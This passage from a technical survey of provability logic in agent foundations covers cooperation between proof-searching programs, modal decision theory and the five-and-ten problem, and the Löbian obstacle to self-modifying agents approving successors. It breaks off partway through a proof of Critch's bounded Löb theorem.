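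The original PrudentBot defects against G because G sometimes cooperates with DefectBot and so fails the DefectBot test. Oesterheld changes the test to require a proof that the opponent defects against DefectBot with probability at least θ. The two programs then cooperate as long as θ is at most 1 − ε. PA can prove that G passes without assuming its own consistency, because G defects after running DefectBot, whereas FairBot defects after failing to find a proof.

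### Which outcomes can simulation reach?

Tennenholtz proved that program equilibria can give players any payoffs they could get by choosing their actions independently, possibly at random, as long as each player gets at least their minimax value. This is the lowest payoff the others can force on a player who responds as well as possible. His proof uses programs that compare their source code. Cooper and colleagues ask which of these payoffs are still possible if programs may only run each other.

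Oesterheld's program already has difficulties with three players. If each program simulates both of the others whenever it does not cooperate outright, the number of simulations can double at each step. When ε is less than 1/2, the process ends with probability only ε/(1 − ε), which is about 1% when ε is 0.01. Simulating one randomly chosen player avoids this, but the simulation may show that player defecting without showing whether the defection was meant to punish somebody else.

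Cooper and colleagues solve both problems by giving each program a time step. Each program receives a sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1 and counts how many come before the first one below ε. If this count, T, is 0, the program acts immediately. Otherwise it runs all the programs, including itself, on the same sequence with some of the first numbers removed, which puts them at earlier time steps, so no chain of simulations is longer than T. The program also gets a history of T rounds, so it can identify who defected first. If it stores results instead of repeating simulations, its average running time is at most polynomial in 1/ε.

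If all programs receive the same random sequence, they can reach any payoffs that the players could obtain by coordinating their actions, provided each player gets strictly more than their minimax value. Without shared randomness, the programs can reach fewer outcomes. Cooper and colleagues show this with an example of three pirates dividing 30 gold pieces.

- If all three cooperate, they get 10 each.
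- A pirate who defects gets 14, and those who do not defect get nothing. If all three defect, only the first two get 14.
- If two pirates hire a lawyer, everyone gets 9, whatever the third pirate does. A single lawyer cannot stop a defector.

Two pirates can use lawyers to punish a defector only if they both hire them. Suppose pirate 1 defects with probability 3/4, using a random number that stays the same across all the simulations another pirate runs. Each of the other two then sees no defection with probability 1/4, independently of the other. They both hire lawyers with probability at most 9/16, and pirate 1 averages 10.75 pieces. If they punish by defecting instead, pirate 1 averages about 10.66. Both averages are above 10, so full cooperation is not an equilibrium of these programs.

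More elaborate simulations do not help the pirates. Take any programs that use their opponents' code only by running it and that halt whatever moves the others make. A program's time step is now the greatest depth of its simulations. A program that defects only from time step t on can be caught only by programs at step t + 1 or later. Let t be the last step that pirate 1 reaches with probability at least 3/4, and suppose pirate 1 defects from that step on. Given the payoffs, the threat of lawyers deters this only if pirate 2 reaches step t + 1 with probability at least 3/4. By the same reasoning, deterring pirate 2 from defecting at step t + 1 or later requires pirate 1 to reach step t + 2 with probability at least 3/4, which contradicts the choice of t.

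The pirates' difficulty arises because the punishment works only when two players carry it out together. This difficulty disappears if each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions, one from each player's action. Cooper and colleagues prove that in such games, which include our Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs can reach any payoffs in Tennenholtz's range without shared randomness, as long as each player gets strictly more than their minimax value.

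Even between two players, the number of simulations can matter. In another example, player 1 has $3 and can keep it or send it to player 2. Money sent doubles to $6, and player 2 either returns $4 or keeps everything. Suppose player 1's program simulates player 2 once and sends the money if the simulated player 2 returns the $4. If player 2 keeps everything with probability q, player 2 averages (1 − q)(2 + 4q) dollars. This is $2.25 when q is 1/4, more than the $2 player 2 gets by always returning the $4. If player 1 instead runs two independent simulations and sends the money only if both return the $4, the average is (1 − q)²(2 + 4q), which is never more than $2. This two-simulation program can therefore sustain fair play when player 2 submits a program that always returns the $4, whereas the programs based on time steps cannot sustain fair play in this game. Nobody has determined exactly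 which outcomes simulation can reach without shared randomness.

### Probabilities instead of proofs

Two other approaches replace proof with probability, and each drops a different assumption. Reflective oracles drop the assumption that an agent is an ordinary program. The agent can consult an idealized device that answers questions about the probable output of any program, including programs that consult the same device. In borderline cases, the device may answer at random. Logical induction keeps agents computable but drops the requirement that they have a proof before they act. As Levine explains, a logical inductor gives each sentence a price, which serves as a probability and changes as more theorems become known. The prices must prevent any trader limited to polynomial time and bounded losses from making unlimited profits. According to *Prediction Based Robust Cooperation*, these approaches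 ease the problem that Löb's theorem creates for agents that want to trust their own reasoning, but lose the cooperation that the theorem provides. The post replaces FairBot with NicerBot, which cooperates with a probability slightly higher than the one it expects from its opponent. Two NicerBots cooperate, but they are not in equilibrium, because an opponent can defect with that small extra probability and still receive full cooperation.

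## What does the method show about an agent reasoning about its own action?

The method also works for a single agent in an environment that responds to its action. An example is Newcomb's problem, which Barasz and colleagues compare to the Prisoner's Dilemma with shared source code. An agent may take only a closed box, or both that box and an open one containing $1,000. A predictor has put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and otherwise left it empty.

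Suppose the predictor works by running the agent's program. The environment then runs this program twice, once to fill the box and once to see what the agent takes. The agent cannot run the environment without starting an endless regress, so it has to reason about the environment through proofs.

### A decision problem in modal form

Benja Fallenstein, a researcher at MIRI, built this asymmetry into two definitions. In a modal decision problem, each outcome has a formula that specifies how it depends on the agent's action, which may appear inside or outside boxes. In a modal decision theory, each action has a formula in which the outcomes appear only inside boxes. GL must prove that the agent takes exactly one action and that exactly one outcome occurs.

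In Newcomb's problem, let a mean that the agent takes only the closed box. Both runs of the agent's program give the same result, so the agent gets $1,000,000 if a is true and $1,000 if it is false.

We find the agent's action by substituting the environment's formulas into the agent's. Every action on the right-hand side is then inside a box, even if it was outside one in the environment's formulas. The fixed-point theorem therefore gives exactly one solution, which we can evaluate level by level, as we did for matches between modal agents.

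### The five-and-ten problem

An agent that wants as much money as possible can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill. *Embedded Agency* (2019) credits this problem to Fallenstein and uses it to show why an agent has difficulty reasoning about actions it does not take.

Let p mean that the agent takes five, so that ¬p means it takes ten. We write u₁₀, u₅ and u₀ for the outcomes in which it gets ten dollars, five dollars and nothing. The environment is

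u₁₀ ↔ ¬p, u₅ ↔ p, u₀ ↔ ⊥.

Suppose the agent takes five if it proves that taking five yields five and taking ten yields nothing. Otherwise it takes ten:

p ↔ □((p → u₅) ∧ (¬p → u₀)).

This seems a sensible rule, since five is the better choice if ten yields nothing. We can simplify the equation:

1. p → u₅ is p → p, a tautology.
2. ¬p → u₀ is ¬p → ⊥, which is equivalent to p.
3. The equation is therefore p ↔ □p, which is Henkin's equation, and its solution is ⊤.

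The agent takes five. Löb's theorem enters at step 3, where it turns ⊢ □p → p into ⊢ p.

The agent has made no logical error. Because it takes five, every conditional that begins "if the agent takes ten" is true, including "if the agent takes ten, it gets nothing". PA also proves that if the agent takes ten, it gets ten, but the agent's rule does not take that into account. *Spurious Counterfactuals* applies the term in its title to evaluations of an action that are too low and are provable only because they are self-fulfilling. According to *Embedded Agency*, more thought or learning does not correct the mistake.

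A more natural agent can satisfy the same equation, so the result does not require a rule chosen to produce it. *UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) studies agents that go through the possible outcomes of each action in a fixed order, record the first one they can prove, and take the action with the highest recorded outcome. Suppose such an agent tries u₅ first for taking five, and u₀ first for taking ten. It records five dollars for taking five. For taking ten, it records zero dollars if □(¬p → u₀) holds, and ten dollars otherwise. It therefore takes five exactly when □(¬p → u₀) holds, so again p ↔ □p.

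Someone else could also supply the misleading proof. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* describes an agent that receives a proof from outside, checks it, and acts on it if it is valid. A malicious supplier can make this agent choose badly by giving it a valid but spurious proof.

### Searching from the best outcome down

We can repair the agent by changing the order of its search:

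1. Go through the outcomes from best to worst.
2. For each outcome, go through the actions in a fixed order. If PA proves that taking the action yields the outcome, take that action and stop.
3. If every search fails, take a default action.

This is modal updateless decision theory, or modal UDT. In updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, an agent evaluates whole policies, which specify an action for each possible observation, instead of first updating on what it observes. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) discusses policy selection as one of two recent insights in decision theory. The problems in this section involve no observations, so a policy is just an action. In 2011, Vladimir Slepnev, who devised FairBot, gave a proof-based version of the theory, which he later put into modal form.

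In the five-and-ten problem, suppose that modal UDT considers five before ten.

1. It first looks for a proof of p → u₁₀. This is p → ¬p, which is equivalent to ¬p. If □¬p is true, the agent takes five.
2. Otherwise it looks for a proof of ¬p → u₁₀. This is ¬p → ¬p, so the search succeeds and the agent takes ten.

The equation p ↔ □¬p has the solution □⊥, so the agent takes ten if PA is consistent. PA cannot prove that the agent takes ten, but PA+1 can.

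If modal UDT considers ten before five, its first search succeeds, and PA proves that it takes ten. PA then also proves that if it takes five, it gets nothing, and proves the same conditional for any other amount. These spurious conditionals do not affect the agent's choice here because the search has already stopped.

More generally, suppose the search stops at a proof that action i yields outcome j. The agent takes i, and if PA is sound, it gets j. So a spurious proof cannot make the agent stop at an outcome it then fails to get.

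An earlier repair, by Vladimir Nesov, adds a step before the search for outcomes. If the agent finds a proof that it will not take some action, it immediately takes that action, which researchers call "playing chicken with the universe". If PA is sound, the agent never finds such a proof, because taking the action would make the proof's conclusion false. Suppose we add this step to our first agent and let it check five before ten. It takes five if □¬p is true. Otherwise it takes ten, either because □p is true and the new step makes it do so, or because □p is false and its original rule chooses five only when □p holds. The equation is again p ↔ □¬p, so modal UDT already plays chicken implicitly in this problem.

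Benson-Tilsen is not fully satisfied with the explicit step, because the agent seems to sabotage its self-knowledge and might delete the step if it could edit its own code. But he proves that something similar is unavoidable for his agents. If the outcome depends only on the action and PA can prove what each action yields, the only search order that guarantees the best result starts with the highest possible outcome for every action.

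### When modal UDT is optimal

In forum posts from 2014 and 2015, Fallenstein asked how well modal UDT does on decision problems in general. The main result covers provably extensional problems, where GL proves that any two agents that take the same action get the same outcome. This always holds if the agent's action never appears inside a box in the environment's formulas. The five-and-ten problem is provably extensional, as is Newcomb's problem if the predictor runs the agent.

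An extensional problem can still be hard. For example, an environment might reward the first action if PA is consistent and the second if it is not. PA cannot prove which action is rewarded, so the agent needs a stronger theory.

**Theorem.** For every provably extensional modal decision problem, there is a number n such that modal UDT, searching for proofs in PA+n, gets the best outcome any agent can get.

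The proof assumes that every PA+n is sound.

1. Each action leads to the same outcome whoever takes it. The statement that action i leads to its actual outcome is a true closed formula, so it is true from some level on. If n is large enough, PA+n proves this statement for every action.
2. Let i be an action that leads to the best available outcome, j. PA+n proves that taking i yields j, so the search stops at this pair if it has not already stopped.
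3. If it stops earlier, PA+n has proved that some action yields an outcome at least as good as j. The agent takes that action and, by soundness, gets that outcome.

Fallenstein's original version added the true facts about the environment as axioms. Fallenstein and Marcello Herreshoff then noticed that a consistency axiom is enough. In a later version, modal UDT does at least as well as any other modal decision theory T on the same problem if modal UDT searches in a sound theory that proves what T does and what outcome T gets.

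### "Evil" decision problems

The number n depends on the problem, and no single modal decision theory is optimal on every extensional problem. Fallenstein proved this by formalizing an argument from the forum user drnickbone. For any modal decision theory T, there is an "evil" problem whose payoffs depend on what T does on that same problem. The action T takes pays five dollars, and any other action pays ten. The fixed-point theorem guarantees that this circular description defines a problem. T gets five dollars, while an agent that always takes a different action gets ten.

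As an example, let T be modal UDT with proofs in PA and two actions, and let b mean that T takes the first. PA proves that T cannot get ten dollars on its own evil problem, so the searches run as follows:

1. "The first action yields ten" is equivalent to ¬b. If □¬b is true, T takes the first action.
2. "The second action yields ten" is equivalent to b. If □b is true, T takes the second action.
3. "The first action yields five" is provable, so otherwise T takes the first action.

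The equation is b ↔ (□¬b ∨ ¬□b).

| | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| □¬b | true | false | false | false |
| □b | true | true | false | false |
| b | true | false | true | true |

T takes the first action and gets five dollars. Since b is true from level 2 on, PA+2 proves b and therefore proves that the second action pays ten dollars. Modal UDT with proofs in PA+2 gets ten dollars on this problem, but it has an evil problem of its own.

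It is debatable whether this counts against T. A reply to Fallenstein's post objects that the problem merely contains a computation that is slightly too difficult for T but that a more powerful agent can do. T also could not have gained by choosing differently, because the environment would have predicted that choice too, so T does badly only in comparison with other agents.

### Environments that predict by proof

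The optimality theorem no longer applies if the environment tries to prove what the agent will do, since the agent's action then appears inside a box. Suppose one environment gives a reward if □a is true and another gives one if □¬a is true. An agent that always does a gets the first reward, and one that never does a gets the second. No modal decision theory gets both. All boxes are true at level 0, so the agent acts the same way in both environments at that level. If it does a at level 0, □¬a is false from level 1 on and it loses the second reward. If it does not, □a is false from level 1 on and it loses the first.

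Fallenstein also found a version of the five-and-ten problem on which modal UDT makes a more troubling mistake. Taking ten now yields ten dollars unless PA proves that the agent takes five, in which case it yields nothing:

u₁₀ ↔ (¬p ∧ ¬□p), u₅ ↔ p, u₀ ↔ (¬p ∧ □p).

If PA is consistent, an agent that always takes ten gets ten dollars. Modal UDT, considering five first, searches as follows:

1. p → u₁₀ is again equivalent to ¬p. If □¬p is true, the agent takes five.
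2. ¬p → u₁₀ is equivalent to □p → p. By the internal form of Löb's theorem, PA proves this only if it proves p. If □p is true, the agent takes ten.
3. p → u₅ is a tautology, so otherwise the agent takes five.

This is the equation we solved for b, so the agent takes five. In the table, it takes ten only at level 1, where □p is true and ten yields nothing. PA therefore proves that if the agent takes ten, it gets nothing. The agent seems to know what each action leads to, but it is wrong about what taking ten would yield, which is what matters for its choice.

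Whether a stronger theory helps depends on which action the agent considers first. If it considers ten first, it still takes five when it searches in PA, but takes ten when it searches in PA+1. If it considers five first, no PA+n is enough. Searching in PA+n, it takes five at levels 0 to n and ten at level n + 1. By that point □p is true, so taking ten yields nothing, and the agent takes five at every higher level.

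Newcomb's problem also changes if the predictor fills the closed box only when PA proves that the agent will take just that box. On this version, the Haskell program's output contradicted the whiteboard proof: modal UDT takes its default action. We can confirm this by hand for an agent that searches in PA and considers taking one box first. With two actions and four possible outcomes, from $1,001,000 down to nothing, there are eight searches.

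| | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PA proves "one box" | true | true | false | false | false |
| Agent takes | one box | both | both | one box | the default |

From level 4 on, all eight searches fail. The closed box is empty whatever the default is, because the agent takes both boxes at levels 1 and 2. The agent gets $1,000 if it defaults to taking both boxes and nothing if it defaults to taking one.

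Another possible repair is to let the agent move to a stronger theory after each failed search, so that later searches can use the consistency of the earlier theories. *PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* tests this escalating agent in environments whose predictor uses a theory stronger than any the agent reaches. In one environment, the predictor fails to predict the agent's action. In another, the agent gets five dollars, while an agent that always takes the other action gets ten. The escalating agent would have to prove that the predictor's theory is consistent, but none of its theories can prove this.

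## Why can an agent not prove that its own proofs are reliable?

An agent that wants to replace itself with a better program has the same difficulty with its own theory that the escalating agent had with the predictor's theory.

Suppose an agent takes an action b only if its theory T proves Safe(b), the sentence that doing b never leads to disaster. The agent can also write a successor program that follows the same rule and hand control to it, but only after proving that the successor will be safe.

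An agent can't check its successor's future actions one at a time, because an agent that could predict a smarter successor's actions in detail would already be as smart as the successor. Fallenstein and Soares (2015) call this the Vingean principle in *Vingean Reflection*. According to the wiki entry *Vingean reflection*, people had good grounds to expect the chess computer Deep Blue to play to win because they knew how it searched game trees, even though they didn't know what moves it would make. The agent needs a similarly general conclusion about its successor: for every b, if the successor does b, then Safe(b).

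### The missing premise

In this argument □ refers to proofs in T, which contains PA.

1. If the successor does b, then □Safe(b). This follows from its source code.
2. □Safe(b) → Safe(b).
3. If the successor does b, then Safe(b), from lines 1 and 2.

T has to prove line 2 for every b, because the agent doesn't know which actions the successor will consider. Let d be an action that T proves to be unsafe, such as setting off a bomb.

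1. T proves □Safe(d) → Safe(d), by assumption.
2. T proves Safe(d), by Löb's theorem.
3. T proves ¬Safe(d), so T is inconsistent.

An agent with such a theory would approve its successor, but it would also approve setting off the bomb. Researchers call this the Löbian obstacle.

The obstacle blocks one argument for a successor, but some changes don't need that argument. If the agent replaces a slow sorting routine with a faster one, it can prove that both give the same output. The agent needs line 2 when the successor may make different decisions, for instance because the successor looks for proofs in a new way.

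*a simple model of the loebstacle* describes a sequence of agents that search for proofs in PA, starting with the highest utility, much like modal UDT. Each agent can quit, explode, or continue, which hands control to the next agent. Ideally, they would continue forever. But at level 0 every search succeeds, so each agent takes the first action on its list. If the next agent's list starts with exploding, PA cannot prove that continuing avoids an explosion.

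### Gödel machines

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is a design for a program that uses proofs to improve itself. *AI reflection problem* explains that the machine acts according to some mediocre algorithm while it searches for a proof that replacing its whole source code leads to higher utility than keeping it. When it finds such a proof, it makes the replacement. Keeping the code includes the option of switching later, so the proof also shows that switching now is better than waiting.

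Fallenstein and Soares (2014) argue in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* that this machine meets the Löbian obstacle. Suppose the machine is about to become G, but considers becoming G′ instead, which has a slightly different proof searcher. It must prove that G′ will do at least as well as G. The natural argument is that G′ will make only changes it has proved useful, but this helps only if what G′ proves is true. Their claim is about this general argument, and the machine might still find a different proof for a particular G′.

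### Successors with weaker theories

One way to avoid this problem is to give the successor a weaker theory. Suppose the agent uses PA+(n+1) and the successor uses PA+n. If a disaster happens in a computable world, PA can prove that it does by tracing events up to that time, just as it can confirm a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture. By the same argument as for the conjecture, PA+(n+1) proves that whatever PA+n proves safe is safe.

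| Generation | Its theory | Strongest PA+n it can approve for a successor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | PA+3 | PA+2 |
| 2 | PA+2 | PA+1 |
| 3 | PA+1 | PA |
| 4 | PA | none |

Each generation loses an axiom, which can change how the agent acts. Consider a device that causes a disaster if it ever finds a contradiction in PA+2. An agent that uses PA+3 can prove that the device is safe to switch on. Its successor, which uses PA+2, can't, because that would amount to proving PA+2's consistency within PA+2. Starting from a larger n only delays the point at which the added axioms run out, and the designers must decide in advance how many replacements to allow.

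Fallenstein and Soares's 2015 report combines a descending chain of this kind with an agent divided into two parts. A suggester proposes an action with a proof, and a verifier checks the proof. The parent can approve a successor without understanding its suggester, however clever, but it still has to establish that the verifier's theory is reliable.

### A descent with no last step

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013) studies agents that approve the construction of very similar agents with similar goals, so that the pattern repeats like tiles. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff show that technical methods can avoid the obstacle, but they regard the underlying puzzles about rational coherence as only partly solved.

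One such method is a chain of theories that goes down forever. Let S be PA with the axiom that every PA+n is consistent. For each n, let Tₙ be PA with the following axiom:

*If no number up to n codes a proof of a contradiction in S, then Tₙ₊₁ is consistent.*

The diagonal lemma allows this circular definition. Tₙ can prove whether each number up to n codes such a proof. If S is consistent, none of them does, so Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent. An agent that uses Tₙ can then approve a successor that uses Tₙ₊₁, and the chain of successors never ends.

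We still have to show that these theories are consistent.

1. Suppose S is inconsistent, and let N be the smallest code of a contradiction in S. From T_N on, the axiom is trivially true, so T_N is equivalent to PA, the theory before it to PA+1, and T₀ to PA+N. S can follow this reasoning, and its axiom says that PA+N is consistent. So S proves that if S is inconsistent, T₀ is consistent.
2. Suppose T₀ is inconsistent. S can verify this, so by step 1 it proves its own consistency. By Gödel's second theorem, S is then inconsistent.
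3. If PA is sound, S is sound and therefore consistent. So T₀ is consistent, and the same argument works for every Tₙ.

The successor's theory is still weaker than its parent's. A stranger drawback is that no agent in the chain can ever settle whether S is consistent, a question that has nothing to do with its work. PA can carry out the argument in steps 1 and 2, so it proves that if S is consistent, Tₙ is too. If Tₙ proved that S is consistent, it would therefore prove its own consistency and so be inconsistent.

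### The same theory with a limited promise

Another method, parametric polymorphism, lets every generation use the same theory and weakens what the agent has to prove. Let κ be a new symbol for an unspecified natural number. The theory P is PA with an axiom for each formula φ(κ):

*If P proves φ(κ) and κ > 0, then φ(κ − 1).*

These axioms are true for every value of κ. They hold trivially when κ is 0. If they are true when κ is k, then everything P proves is true when κ is k, which is what the axioms require when κ is k + 1.

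Suppose an agent acts at time t only if P proves that its action keeps the world safe until time t + κ. At time 0, it considers a successor that will follow the same rule at time 1. Whatever the successor does, P will have proved that the world stays safe until time 1 + κ. If κ > 0, the axiom lets the agent conclude that the world stays safe until time 1 + (κ − 1) = κ, which is what it had to prove at time 0.

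Since P's theorems are true for every value of κ, we can see from outside that the world stays safe forever. The agent can't draw this conclusion, because P proves safety only up to κ.

### Putting off a task forever

Both methods suit goals that can fail only at a definite time. Suppose instead that the agent's goal is for someone to press a button eventually. It can press the button today or leave it to tomorrow's agent, which has the same goal. If the agent could assume that its successors' proofs are reliable, it would reason that tomorrow's agent will either press the button or leave it only after proving that someone will press it later. Someone would press the button either way, so today's agent would leave it. Every later agent would reason the same way, and nobody would ever press the button.

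This is the procrastination paradox. According to MIRI's summary of the 2014 paper by Fallenstein and Soares, naive approaches in their model lead either to this paradox or to the Löbian obstacle. Knowing that a successor's theory is consistent doesn't prevent the paradox. If nobody ever presses the button, no finite computation shows it, so a consistent theory may wrongly prove that somebody will.

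Parametric polymorphism avoids the paradox if the agent has to prove that someone will press the button by time t + κ. Because κ might be 0, the agent cannot prove that waiting would meet this deadline, so it presses the button at once. But it would also refuse a sensible delay.

Fallenstein and Soares expect a self-improving system to leave most of its architecture unchanged most of the time. They show that their agent can justify minor changes if certain assumptions about the external world hold.

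### Does an agent need such a proof?

Mathematicians rely on PA without having proved in PA that it is sound, and critics of this research argue that an artificial agent could likewise rely on well-founded confidence instead of proof. It could also choose successors that are easy to verify. For example, it might divide the possible states of the world into finitely many groups and check every transition between groups, as existing program analysis tools do.

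Defenders reply that this works for the next program but not for a distant successor designed using principles the first agent doesn't know. The only argument available for that successor's safety is that safe agents build only safe agents, which requires the missing premise. Defenders also doubt that informal confidence can be high enough. If each of a billion modifications has an independent one-in-a-million chance of going wrong, about a thousand will go wrong. Keeping the chance of any failure to 1% would require a risk of about one in 100 billion per modification.

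The reply about numbers is weaker than it looks, because a proof of safety is only as reliable as the description of the world it starts from, and no description of the real world is nearly reliable enough. The reply about distant successors is stronger, though critics point out that nobody has produced a working system that the obstacle stops. Fallenstein and Soares think real agents are unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on proofs. They study proofs as the best available formal model of abstract reasoning about a successor, since the usual model, maximizing expected utility, doesn't satisfy the Vingean principle.

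A weaker proposal requires the agent to prove only that an action is safe *if its own proofs are reliable*. If this means adding to a theory the axiom that the enlarged theory is consistent, the enlarged theory is inconsistent by Gödel's theorem. If it means acting when PA proves ¬□⊥ → Safe(b), the agent is using PA+1, which is PA with ¬□⊥ added as an axiom. A successor with the same rule also uses PA+1, so the agent would have to prove PA+1 reliable.

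The designers could also keep part of the system fixed. A comment on *seeking collaborators*, a post about research on tiling agents, suggests accepting a fixed "meta level" in the learning algorithm, which might make desirable properties easier to prove. Amin proposes in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* that every modification a program makes to itself should come with a proof. If the proof checker never changes, its designers can vouch for it so the agent doesn't have to, but the agent can't improve it.

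Some recent self-improving systems do not use proofs. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues) describes coding agents that edit their own code and choose modifications by estimating how promising they are for further self-improvement. It reports that an agent's benchmark score is an imperfect guide to its potential for self-improvement. Such a system avoids the Löbian obstacle, but its estimates do not guarantee anything about its successors.

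Undated notes titled *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* look for a guarantee in terms of expected utility. In their derivation, an error in the agent's knowledge of its own future choice carries over to the final result without growing. The error still has to shrink to zero as the agent learns, and the derivation does not show that it does.

### Löb-safe logics

In *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, Ahrenbach (2024) changes the principles of belief instead. Let Bφ mean that the agent believes φ. The standard logic of belief has counterparts of D1, D2 and D3. The counterpart of D3 is positive introspection, the principle that an agent that believes φ also believes that it believes φ. The logic also has the axiom ¬B⊥, which means that the agent doesn't believe a contradiction.

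If the agent can form self-referential sentences, Löb's theorem holds for B. The axiom ¬B⊥ then leads to a contradiction, just as PA would be inconsistent if it proved its own consistency.

Ahrenbach therefore drops positive introspection. He adds an operator K for knowledge, where Kφ implies both φ and Bφ. He also adds a weaker principle, Reasonable Belief, under which an agent believes φ only if it does not believe that it doesn't know φ. The usual proof of Löb's theorem no longer works. The agent can also believe that its own beliefs are consistent, since applying D1 to ¬B⊥ gives B¬B⊥.

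But to approve a successor that reasons as it does, the agent needs B(Bφ → φ), and the new logic doesn't provide this. A model with three worlds, w, v and u, is a counterexample. For belief, w has access to v and u, v has access to u, and u has access to itself. For knowledge, each world also has access to itself. All the axioms hold in this model. Let p be false at v and true elsewhere. Then Bp is true at v but p is false there, so Bp → p is false at v. Since w has access to v, B(Bp → p) is false at w.

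Ahrenbach considers a stronger principle, Overconfident Belief, under which an agent that believes φ also believes that it knows φ. This is closer to what the agent needs, but he rejects it because it brings back positive introspection and with it Löb's theorem. He also proposes a weaker logic that replaces Reasonable Belief with Supported Belief. This logic proves nothing that the first doesn't, so the counterexample applies to it too.

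An agent whose beliefs are the theorems of PA can't adopt either logic, because D3 is a fact about PA's proofs that the agent's designers cannot change. Agents that give up Löb's theorem might also lose the cooperation that two FairBots achieve through it. Ahrenbach leaves open whether agents with his logics would cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

The knowledge operator has a more serious problem. Ahrenbach insists that a logic for reflective agents must allow self-referential sentences, so take a sentence ψ equivalent to ¬Kψ.

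1. Kψ → ψ, because knowledge implies truth.
2. Kψ → ¬Kψ, from line 1 and the definition of ψ. Hence ¬Kψ.
3. ψ, from line 2 and the definition of ψ.
4. Kψ, from line 3 by the counterpart of D1 for K. This contradicts line 2.

The argument uses neither positive introspection nor Löb's theorem, so a logic can be Löb-safe by Ahrenbach's definition and still be inconsistent once it contains ψ. In *A machine that knows its own code*, Alexander (2013) drops a different principle, K(Kφ → φ), by which the machine knows that whatever it knows is true. Earlier proofs that an idealized machine cannot know its own code all assumed this principle. Without it, Alexander constructs a machine that does know its own code.

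## Does Löb's theorem survive a limit on proof length?

The FairBot of the earlier sections may search forever, so nobody could enter it in a real tournament. A program that always returns an answer needs a budget k, the greatest length of proof, in symbols, that it will consider. Let FB_k be the program that cooperates if and only if it finds a proof of at most k symbols that its opponent cooperates with it. We write □_k φ for the sentence "φ has a proof of at most k symbols". For every opponent X,

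⊢ FB_k(X) = C ↔ □_k(X(FB_k) = C).

Two copies of FB_k defect when k = 10, because the sentence they would have to prove is longer than ten symbols. Their behavior when k is large is less obvious.

Barasz and colleagues at first assured readers that agents with limited proof searches would behave like those with unlimited ones. In 2021 they revised their paper to say that bounded analogues of its results had yet to be proved. MIRI recalls that some readers had objected to the infinite searches and worried that some results would not carry over to finite computations. That worry was reasonable, because the most obvious bounded version of Löb's theorem is false.

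### Why a single budget is not enough

The obvious version fixes a number k and replaces □ with □_k: if ⊢ □_k φ → φ, then ⊢ φ. Let φ be ⊥. Only finitely many strings have up to k symbols, so PA can check each one and confirm that none is a proof of ⊥. So PA proves ¬□_k ⊥, which is the same as □_k ⊥ → ⊥. If the obvious version were true, PA would prove ⊥.

With a limit on proof length, the eleven-line proof of Löb's theorem fails at line 8. Line 7 turns a proof of ψ into a longer proof of φ. The assumption □_k φ → φ covers only proofs of up to k symbols, so it may not apply to the longer proof.

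Andrew Critch avoided this problem by treating k as a variable. PA proves ¬□_k ⊥ separately for k = 1, k = 2 and so on, by longer and longer checks. It does not prove the general statement ∀k ¬□_k ⊥, because that is the consistency of PA. If we require one proof that covers every k, the counterexample no longer applies. A single proof also has a fixed length, while the budget k can be arbitrarily large.

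The logician Pavel Pudlák had already studied statements that a theory has no proof of a contradiction up to a given length. In *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4*, Critch writes that he could probably have cited this work for a fairly quick proof, except that his agents often refer to the lengths of the proofs being written about them. For example, the sentence FB_k(FB_k) = C mentions k, which is also the length limit for the proofs of that sentence that count. Most of Critch's work went into getting around this.

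### What each step costs

The length of a proof depends on how we write numbers. If we wrote k as s(s(…0)), with one s for each unit, the sentence FB_k(FB_k) = C would have more than k symbols, and FB_k could never find a proof of it. Binary notation avoids this. We can write 13 in PA as 1 + 2·(0 + 2·(1 + 2·1)), where 1 and 2 stand for s(0) and s(s(0)). A number k takes roughly log₂ k steps of this kind, so a million takes about 20, and doubling k adds one more.

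It also costs something to confirm that a proof is correct. To prove □_n φ from an actual proof of φ, PA has to name that proof and check each of its lines. Let e(n) be an upper bound on the length of this confirmation when the original proof has n symbols. The three derivability conditions then become:

| | Without a limit | With a limit |
|---|---|---|
| D1 | If ⊢ φ, then ⊢ □φ | If φ has a proof of n symbols, □_n φ has a proof of at most e(n) symbols |
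| D2 | □(φ → χ) → (□φ → □χ) | □_m(φ → χ) → (□_n φ → □_r χ), where r = 2m + n |
| D3 | □φ → □□φ | □_n φ → □_e(n) □_n φ |

For D2, the combined proof consists of the two given proofs, which have at most m and n symbols, followed by the line χ. Since χ is part of φ → χ, it has fewer than m symbols. The exact numbers depend on the proof format, but some increase is unavoidable.

So the sentences provable within k symbols are not closed under modus ponens. GL requires this closure, so we cannot use GL, or the tables of levels based on it, to calculate with □_k.

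We need one more rule because k is now a variable. Suppose PA proves ∀k φ(k). To get a proof of φ(k) for a particular k, we copy the general proof and put the number k into its conclusion. The general proof has the same length for every k, so the result has at most c·log k symbols for some constant c (for k ≥ 2). PA can also prove this bound.

### Critch's theorem

Critch proved the following theorem in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016). The journal version is *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem, and a Robust Cooperation Criterion* (2019).

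**Bounded Löb's theorem.** Let p(k) be a formula with one free variable, and let f be a computable function that grows fast enough. If

⊢ ∀k (□_f(k) p(k) → p(k)),

then there is a number k̂ such that PA proves p(k) for all k > k̂.

Roughly, f grows fast enough if, for every constant c, f(k) eventually exceeds the length needed to confirm a proof of length c log k. If e is a polynomial, f(k) = k grows fast enough, because every power of log k is eventually smaller than k.

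The proof follows the eleven lines we used for Löb's theorem. The sentence ψ now depends on k and has its own limit on proof length, h(k). We choose h so that it eventually exceeds every multiple of log k but e(h(k)) stays well below f(k). For polynomial e and f(k) = k, we can take h(k) = (log k)². We ignore the small amount of proof length needed to calculate h(k).

Working in PA, we show:

1. For all k, ψ(k) ↔ (□_h(k) ψ(k) → p(k)), by the diagonal lemma.
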